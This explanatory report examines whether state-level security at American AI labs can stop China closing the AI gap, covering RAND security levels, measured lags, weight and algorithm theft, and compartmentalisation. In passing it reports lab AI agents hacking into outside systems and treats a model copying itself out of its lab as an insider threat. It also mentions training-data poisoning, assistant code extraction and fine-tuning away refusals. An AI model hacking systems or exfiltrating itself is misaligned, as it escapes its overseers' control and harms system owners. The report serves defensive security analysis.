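# Can state-level security at AI labs stop a rival from catching up?

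## What does a rival need in order to catch up, and what does lab security protect?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable ones. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind, and they publish many of their models for anyone to download. Some strategists think the United States could keep or extend its lead by securing its AI labs against the best foreign intelligence services. Whether that works depends on what a rival lacks and how much of it is inside the labs.

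### What goes into a model, and who holds it

To train a model, developers run enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correct the numbers, a little at a time, until the network does its job well. The numbers they end up with are the model weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for today's leading models at several terabytes. (Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

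In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name three main inputs to a model's capabilities: compute (the processing power that AI chips supply), data and algorithms. Skilled people should be listed separately, since much of the know-how exists only in their heads.

| What a rival could want | Who holds it | What it is good for |
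|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The lab, on servers it owns or rents | Running one finished model, at once |
| Training code | The lab | Repeating a training run without rewriting the software |
| Algorithmic insights | The lab's code, documents and chat channels; its staff; the public literature | Getting more capability from the same chips and data |
| Skilled people | Their employer, until they leave | Making the insights work and finding new ones |
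| Training data | The open internet, commercial suppliers, the lab | Building any new model |
| AI chips | Chip designers, manufacturers in Taiwan, the owners of data centres | Training and running everything |

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that let a developer get more from the same resources. Some concern the training run itself, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Others concern ways to refine a model after its main training or to run it more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so the same chips could do roughly three times as much each year. A rival that cannot buy more chips can still advance this way. Many of the insights were never secret (Google researchers published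 the transformer in 2017). Toner points out that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence, and researchers regularly take such secrets to their next employer.

Chips and data come largely from outside the AI labs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the vast majority of the world's leading-edge chip plants, and a stolen chip design is of little use unless one of those plants will make the chip. Much of the data comes from the open web, and specialist firms sell the labs the expensive remainder, such as expert-written examples and human ratings of answers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from one of those firms, Mercor, without having to breach any AI lab. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could help train advanced models.

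Stolen weights and stolen insights help a rival in different ways. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), lists only two other things a thief with the weights would need: chips to run the model on, and the architecture, or layout of the network, which the thief might infer from the weights. An insight is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to act on it, but a developer that has those can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. If a rival had stolen the method before its inventors published it, the rival would have gained no model, only an advantage in training each later one.

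A rival can also make its own discoveries. Toner calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and thinks it would be a mistake to make policy as if theft alone explained their progress. Security at American labs, however strict, does not slow the progress that comes from a rival's own research.

### What the security levels cover

The usual yardstick for lab security comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed some thirty experts and catalogued 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. They then set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and matched each to a class of attacker that a lab at that level should be able to stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to advanced AI, tabulates what each class has to spend:

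| Level | Attacker | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority jobs | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
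| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

State-level security means SL5, the last row of the table. RAND describes this level more cautiously than the others. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" the matching attacker, or most of its attempts, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that data centres for running trained models can now meet it with proven technology.

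RAND's security levels describe how well a lab protects its model weights. RAND focused on weights partly because they embody all the money, data and ingenuity that went into the model, and whoever has them can use it without restriction. Weights are also comparatively easy to defend. The file is huge, and most people who work with a model never need to read all of it, so a lab can keep it behind an interface that resists copying. Architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. RAND acknowledged that source code, architecture and data also need protection, but left their confidentiality out of the study. Some of its measures help protect these too, since a lab at SL3 has to hold its suppliers to a matching standard, but they are all designed to protect the weights.

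So SL5 means only that a lab's weights are about as safe as anyone knows how to make them. The lab may be much less secure in other respects. The 2026 RAND study therefore rates the protection of algorithmic insights on a separate scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

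### Two ways of catching up

"Catching up" can mean reaching a fixed capability that the leader already has, or it can mean shortening the lag behind a leader who keeps moving. A rival can do the first repeatedly without ever doing the second. Suppose the leader releases a much better model every January, and the rival matches each one the following July. Every July the rival can do everything the leader's January model could do, but it is still six months behind.

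*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of hard tests. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

Which meaning of "catching up" matters depends on the worry. Somebody who fears a particular capability, such as breaking into hospital networks, cares about when a rival first has it, and a lead only gives them time to prepare, while somebody who wants a lasting military or economic advantage cares about how far the rival lags behind. Stealing a weight file can give the rival a particular capability overnight. It reduces the lag much less over the longer run, because the stolen model becomes outdated as the leader trains the next one. The rival can modify the stolen model and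 build on it, but it needs the inputs to keep pace.

### How far behind the rival is now

Nobody directly measures how far China lags behind the United States in AI. The best available substitute is how far open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) lag behind closed ones, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average was four months. This test is lenient. Epoch AI refitted its index on many resampled versions of the data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI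 required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi, scored 159.4.

Epoch AI's data gives little sign that Chinese firms are selling better models than the ones they give away. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only as a paid service, scored 149.1, below Kimi.

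*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates their lag in hacking skills at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

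The two organisations disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI found that it had grown slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Both can be right, because they measure different skills over different periods, but neither trend looks solid enough to extrapolate.

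Observers' estimates of the American lead vary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) says that Chinese models have tended to run about half a year behind. Axios also cites Stanford's AI Index Report for the view that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

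Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tests differ in what they measure and in whether they are public. On a benchmark of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months, compared with four on the general index. Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Other errors can make the gap look too large. People who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested. However, the larger known bias makes the gap look too small.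 Half a year is a reasonable working estimate for released models, though the true lag is more likely to be longer than shorter.

The newest test result is consistent with this. AISI had warned that it could not tell from its July result whether open models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still finished far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

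All of these figures concern models that outsiders can test, but the labs hold some back. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low partly because leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American lab keeps a model to itself for three months and its Chinese rival publishes at once, the real lag is three months longer than the visible one. Mythos was one such withheld model in the spring of 2026, and Lohn observed that China could not try it out and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The rival may also be holding models back, and outsiders can't check what either side has withheld. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China quite possibly has very good models in private, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

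Lab security also has the most to offer before a model is released, because a rival can't yet buy access to the model and study its answers. Once the model is on sale, the rival can do this however well the weights are protected. How much of its lead would a lab keep if no outsider ever copied its weights or read its code? The rival would still have its own researchers and the published literature, and it could still hire people, query products, and deal with the firms that supply data and chips.

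## Can a lab be secured against the most capable states, and at what cost?

Security can protect a lead only if a lab can keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service willing to spend years and up to a billion dollars to get them. In 2024, RAND thought no lab could do this. Security engineers have since drawn up fairly detailed plans, and much of the debate is now about whether a lab could follow them and still get its work done.

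### Guarding a very large file

The size of the weight file helps the lab only if the lab can slow down the copying. A 4-terabyte file takes less than an hour to copy over a single 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre. If the lab limits all traffic leaving the building to 6 megabits a second, slower than most home broadband, copying takes two months, and the thief has to go unnoticed the whole time. No speed limit will stop the theft of an algorithmic secret that fits into a sentence. Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures (a kilobyte against two terabytes) give a factor of two billion.

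A limit like that need not stop the lab from serving its users. Six megabits a second is about 125,000 English words a second, enough to send text answers to many people. The limit is harder to work within if the lab keeps the same weights in ten data centres. A thief who has broken into all ten can take a tenth of the file from each, so each limit has to be ten times lower. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper the lab.

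RAND's security levels start by reducing the number of copies of the weights, because a bandwidth limit doesn't help if someone has another copy on a laptop. At SL2 the weights stay on servers. At SL3 the lab centralizes control of them, and staff use the model through software designed not to release the weights. SL4 adds output limits built into hardware, since an intruder who controls a computer can switch off a limit set in software. It also adds confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. At SL5 the weights, except those serving customers, are kept on a network with no outside connection. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to eight at SL5, because RAND assumes that a leading state has a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

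*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into a draft design. The group behind it, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit that draws on about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI labs, government and data-centre companies. In the design, the lab's whole research network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Machines can read the weights directly only in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Anything too large to send under that limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

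The buildings follow the rules that the US government applies to rooms for its most sensitive classified material. People enter through a small lobby with two sets of doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Shielding blocks the faint radio emissions that a skilled eavesdropper can use to work out what a computer is doing. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may go in unescorted, and they have to work in pairs.

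These measures don't help if the equipment arrives with a backdoor. The lab therefore buys from approved manufacturers, checks parts for tampering and counterfeits, and puts two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, in case one has a hidden flaw. RAND recommends that labs monitor their supply chain, even for air conditioners, as early as SL3. Training data also needs checking, because an attacker can plant material in it that later makes a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet detect such material reliably.

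### What stolen weights are worth

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024 it put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can use the model straight away. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, points out that the thief can also strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The thief would do this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples), which can also adapt it to new purposes such as hacking or military planning.

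A rival can also learn some of the lab's methods from the file, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in passing. But it does not contain the training data, the training code or the record of what the lab tried and abandoned. A rival that wants to build a better model still has to obtain those for itself, along with the chips for the training run.

How many chips a thief needs to run a stolen model depends on the use. A few servers are enough to study it or plan a cyberattack with it, but using it across a whole economy takes data centres full of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. On that view, a country with a stolen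 copy of the best model and a tenth of its rival's chips would still be far behind.

The argument that a stolen model soon goes out of date is weakest for models that can do AI research themselves, which are the ones a lab would most want to protect. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its research, when its best model would be worth more used inside the lab than sold. Whoever stole that model could use copies of it to develop the next one, though only as many copies as the thief's chips could run.

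### The dispute over feasibility

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to keep weights away from terrorists and small pariah states, but they do not count on lab security to stop a superpower. Between superpowers they rely on the threat of sabotage, which they think is fairly easy to carry out, for instance by covert cyberattack. If they are right, that suggests the same attackers would be hard to keep away from the weights, although sabotaging a training run is probably easier than stealing several terabytes unnoticed. They also call insider threats and the balance between security and productivity "wicked" problems, which no technical fix can settle.

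Specialists also disagree. Some of the people RAND interviewed in 2024 thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Sella Nevo, who led that study, thinks critics misunderstand how much of a lab SL5 would disrupt. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article about what a Manhattan Project for AI would involve, quotes him as saying that putting a whole organisation in a sealed facility is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". He thinks the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who need direct access to the full weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how small those groups should be. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumed that at the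 end of 2024 about 1,000 people at a leading lab could interact with the weights in their daily research.

Nevo's answer works best for a lab guarding only its weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help a rival build something comparable. Their draft puts every access point to the lab's research network, including any remote office in San Francisco, inside a hardened area. This requirement would affect many researchers who never work with the weights.

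Selling access to a model makes its weights even harder to protect. The draft's sealed network is for developing, training and using models inside the lab, and customers are not on it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers can't get the weights out. With encryption, he said, decades of trial and error have shown that you can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. AI systems have no such record, and researchers have already extracted entire chunks of one OpenAI model just by querying it. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all.

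RAND's more recent claim that proven technology is now enough for data centres that run trained models is hard to reconcile with what others wrote the same year. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't promise protection against physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) still listed confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as unfinished. RAND had recommended developing a similar device two years earlier. (Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. Others work for RAND.) Guards, walls and custom equipment may make up for what the chips lack. Still, RAND's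 claim is about what a lab could build, and it doesn't show that a working lab has held off a determined state for several years.

The SL5 Task Force has the more limited aim of giving labs the option of SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads it, spoke of having that option within three years, ideally sooner. The March 2026 draft gives the date as 2028 or 2029, with labs able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips determine the timeline, because security features take years to get into a new chip design and a lab can't add them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also don't know whether anyone can protect a long-distance link between two sites from a leading state. If nobody can, training a single model across distant sites may be impossible under their rules.

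### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast, from April 2025, puts dates on all this. He also tightens RAND's definitions. In his version a lab has reached a given level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt, by the matching class of attacker, to steal them in under two months. For algorithmic secrets he imagines ranking the past month's information by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. The lab passes if it can stop the attacker from getting more than one of them. For the leading American lab he forecast:

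| Date | Size of weight file | Level for weights | Level for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1–2 TB | 2 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5 | 5 |

In the scenario, China steals the lab's best model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and makes the lab's security a top priority. The lab's weights reach security level 5 by the end of the year, which is very fast. Protecting the lab's secrets that quickly depends on AI having taken over most of the research by then, which lets the lab cut the number of people with access to its latest secrets from 2,000 to 100.

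Dean drew partly on polls at two security workshops. At the larger one, in November 2024, 27 people answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would get its weights to SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen doubted that even a crash programme with more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months, and six thought it could. (The Task Force's six months would come after years of preparation, so its target doesn't conflict with this.)

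At the other workshop, in January 2025, about ten people gave a 42% chance that the Stargate cluster, a huge data centre planned for OpenAI, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. They thought an American government project with 200 top researchers would have about a 50% chance of including at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government chose the staff to avoid that. Because these polls are so small and the respondents chose to attend an AI security workshop, the results are better evidence of the mood among specialists than of the actual probabilities.

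Some of Dean's forecast has held up. The best models' weights run to several terabytes, and China seems to be about six months behind, as he assumed. He was less accurate about Chinese security. He expected Chinese companies to start locking down their models in 2026, with the leading one reaching level 3 by December, but well into the year Chinese developers were still publishing some of their strongest models for anyone to download, and security can't protect those. It is too early to judge his forecast of a theft in early 2027.

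### Where the labs stand in late 2026

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart stressed that nobody publicly states the labs' security levels. She estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much less secure. This matches Dean's forecast for that year. But she also said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2, so her estimate may be too high for some labs. More than a year later, Gekker and colleagues wrote that AI labs, governments and large companies had yet to adopt systematic security practices.

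On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights. Such a theft could erase the lead for that model, but not for its successor.

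As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, and Alper writes that few cases are known of any malicious actor stealing weights. By mid-2024, however, RAND had counted one, arguably two, permanent leaks of models among the best of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts by states is only weak evidence that the labs are safe. RAND notes that most of the advanced intrusions found so far had gone on for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. Respondents to Dean's smaller poll put the odds that the American government would notice a theft of weights within a month at slightly below even.

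Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their own AI agents hacked into secure systems elsewhere. These incidents give some idea of how open the labs' networks are, because the agents were working from machines with some path to the outside world, and an air gap is meant to remove every such path. The incidents were not thefts of weights, and they don't show that a spy could have taken the weights out by the same route. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

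The labs have limited commercial reason to go further on their own initiative. Gekker and colleagues think no single company can deal with the threat from states, and they want public money for measures that no company could justify to its investors. The day before Khanna wrote his letters, President Trump said that technology executives had agreed to voluntary AI standards. If most of the specialists at Dean's first workshop are right, no lab will reach SL5 through voluntary standards.

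### What security costs in speed

RAND warns that a lab at SL4 gives up much more productivity and convenience than at the levels below. At SL5, security takes priority even over keeping a system running, so if something critical breaks on the isolated network, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. The Task Force's draft requires code to be tested and signed before it can run where the weights are. Researchers change their code constantly, so they would face that delay repeatedly. Thiergart and colleagues relax the rule slightly by letting AI models run research experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves.

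A lab with strict security could also lose good researchers, and with them some of the lead that the security is meant to protect. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI, and that hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Background checks would shut out others, many of them foreign.

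The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for RAND's 2026 study mostly accepted both that strong security is needed and that it would cost a lot, whichever of the two they stressed. They were split on whether a particular lab's secrets justify the disruption that the top security levels would cause. They were discussing the protection of ideas, which the study predicts will interfere more with daily work than guarding weights does, because ideas come up in every conversation and document. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly called them essential. The intelligence experts have presumably seen more of what states can do, but they are also used to working under such restrictions.

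Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a six-month lead and that the strictest measures slow its progress by 10%. Over a year the lab loses 1.2 months of progress, a fifth of its lead. To make up for that, the measures would have to cut the yearly chance of a theft that wiped out the whole lead by 20 percentage points. If they slowed the lab by only 2%, a cut of 4 points would be enough. Because a stolen model goes out of date, a theft would usually wipe out only part of the lead, so the measures would have to cut the chance of theft by more. A government might still want the measures even if they reduced the lab's lead overall, since a stolen model could do a great deal of harm whether or not the thief caught up.

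## Can algorithms be kept secret?

A lab's ideas are much easier to steal than its weights. Dean puts the key ideas at about a kilobyte a month, compared with two terabytes for the weights, and a thief may not need to use the lab's network at all to get them out. In April 2025 Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at a leading lab had fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of the important insights.

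### How ideas get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer what they call the first systematic plan for protecting such ideas. They consulted 20 specialists, half at a two-day meeting in May 2025 and half remotely, and interviewed eight experts. The specialists judged which attackers could use each method of theft and how well each set of defences would stop them. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted any security level that looked too weak or too strong. The specialists included four security engineers and three experts in spying through human sources, but only one AI researcher. The study is therefore a better guide to how ideas leak than to which ideas matter, and the researchers did not try to value any of them.

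They list 44 methods in nine categories: malicious code, stolen credentials, broken access controls, ways around those controls, attacks specific to AI systems, human intelligence (spying through people), eavesdropping and network intrusion, physical break-ins, and tampering with suppliers. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Five of the six new methods work because people can see, hear and repeat an idea. A spy can watch or listen from outside a building, plant a bug inside it, read over someone's shoulder, draw an employee into conversation, or talk to someone who has left. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

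A listening device in a meeting room can be all a spy needs to steal ideas, but it is at most a first step towards stealing weights. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952.

The specialists worried most about human sources. Some are spies whom a state has bribed, blackmailed, seduced or trained to apply for a job at the lab. Others give away information without realizing it. At a conference dinner, somebody who seems interested in a researcher's work can ask harmless-looking questions and put the answers together afterwards. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

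The specialists think even amateurs could use several of the methods, including logging in with passwords that staff have left exposed, getting into badly configured systems, and tricking employees into helping. These take little skill because they exploit the lab's carelessness.

The labs' own AI tools are another weak point. A coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code may reproduce restricted parts of it for an engineer who isn't allowed to see them. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could extract code and access keys from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant.

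In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology, Toner told the Senate. The New York Times, which made the incident public in July 2024, reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. If so, even SL5 protection for the weights would not have prevented the theft. The Times also reported that OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. It is not publicly known which techniques the intruder learned or whether any rival used them.

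### What makes an idea hard to guard

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how well a lab can guard an insight depends on four properties of the insight: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two other properties, transferability and shelf life, determine how much a thief would want it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models and machines, and shelf life is how long it stays both useful to those who have it and unknown to everyone else.

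Two very different insights illustrate these properties. The first comes from researchers at Google's DeepMind, who found in 2022 that developers were making their models too large. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text did better. DeepMind published the finding, but suppose it had kept the finding secret. The second is one of RAND's examples, a custom training pipeline (the software that runs the whole training process) with tens of thousands of lines of code.

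| Property | "Train a smaller model on more text" | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anyone can remember it | Nobody could recite it |
| Access | Everyone who plans a training run | Many engineers, though most need only parts |
| Medium | Memory, slides, chat messages | Code repositories and the machines that run the code |
| Observability | Clear to anyone who learns the model's size and how much text it saw | Mostly hidden from outside |
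| Transferability | Works for almost any large language model | Partly tied to one lab's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Until someone else runs similar experiments | Long to duplicate in full, but soon out of date |

The idea is harder to protect than the pipeline in nearly every way, and it is probably worth more to a well-equipped rival. The pipeline is too large for an employee to memorize or explain over the phone, but an intruder could still copy it quickly. Fifty thousand lines of code come to about two megabytes, which would take under three seconds to send out even if the lab limited outgoing traffic to 6 megabits a second. The pipeline is easier to protect mainly because the lab knows where the code is, so it can restrict who opens it and record who does.

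Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer's attention mechanism, one of the most important insights in the field, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A lab therefore can't protect its insights just by securing a few large files. Knowing what doesn't work also counts as an insight, because it saves a rival from repeating failed experiments, but few labs would think to guard a list of failures as closely as a new design.

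### Dividing a lab into compartments

The specialists agreed strongly that any serious protection of ideas has to rest on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that each person sees only the part they need. Smaller groups are less likely to include a spy. Dean assumes that about one in 200 staff with access to a leading American lab's secrets is passing them to China, a rate he bases roughly on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a thousand people with access would include about five spies. If each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's, a group of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a group of 20 has a 90% chance.

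Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their insight security levels with an imaginary company that has found a recipe for training models with much less compute. A researcher who chooses the training data on another team needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data. If the company doesn't compartmentalize information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

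Compartments begin at ISL2, where they are only a matter of custom. The researcher can't open the recipe team's files, so her manager asks the head of that team, who sends a summary of only the data's effect. At ISL3, each compartment has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement, and software controls who can enter. Someone in the recipe compartment writes a summary without the techniques and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. The system raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged anything before. If an employee collected material from one compartment after another, there would be a record of it.

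At ISL4, two people have to approve the summary. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server on the data team's side still can't read the recipe team's files. The researcher's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and the operating system tracks any document she makes from it. The company may also plant slightly altered versions of its recipes so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it.

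At ISL5, a staff member who needs information about another team's secret method doesn't know who works on it. The two teams are in separate shielded buildings, and nobody has access to both. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people supervise its delivery to her on a removable drive. Staff can't work on secret methods from home, and they may have to live on site.

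These measures limit what any one spy can get, but the later ones protect documents better than knowledge. A hidden mark is lost when somebody reads the summary and repeats it in their own words. Even if the mark survives, it only helps the company find the culprit, because a leaked idea can't be taken back.

The imaginary request is an easy case because the researcher knows what to ask. Useful discoveries often come from noticing that two pieces of work fit together, which requires someone who can see both. The recipe team might abandon a method because it fails on the company's usual data, unaware that the data team has just built a collection on which it would succeed, and neither team would think to ask the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that barring staff from working in more than one top compartment is "particularly challenging" in AI for this reason.

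Adding compartments makes it harder for researchers to learn from each other. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, and the researchers in any pair might have something useful to share. Somebody must also combine the work for the final training run, which depends on the architecture, the data and the recipe together. The few people who plan that run will know most of what is worth stealing, however many compartments the lab has.

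OpenAI has used a practice called "information tenting" to restrict who can discuss a project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Staff working on the model that became o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project. The company also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), people close to OpenAI said the tightening accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident.

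### Routes that no lab can close

Much of what a rival needs is in print. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations used in the main training of DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's later reasoning model. DeepSeek developed five of them, and the other twelve came from elsewhere. Developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, so the outside share may be even larger. The count excludes methods for refining a model after its main training, which have become more important since. An American lab can stop publishing its own methods, but it cannot stop universities and other companies, many of them Chinese, from publishing theirs.

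A rival can also discover the same algorithm independently. Researchers in different countries read the same papers, use similar chips and want their models to improve in the same ways, so they are likely to run many of the same experiments. Security can only keep a rival from learning which experiments succeeded.

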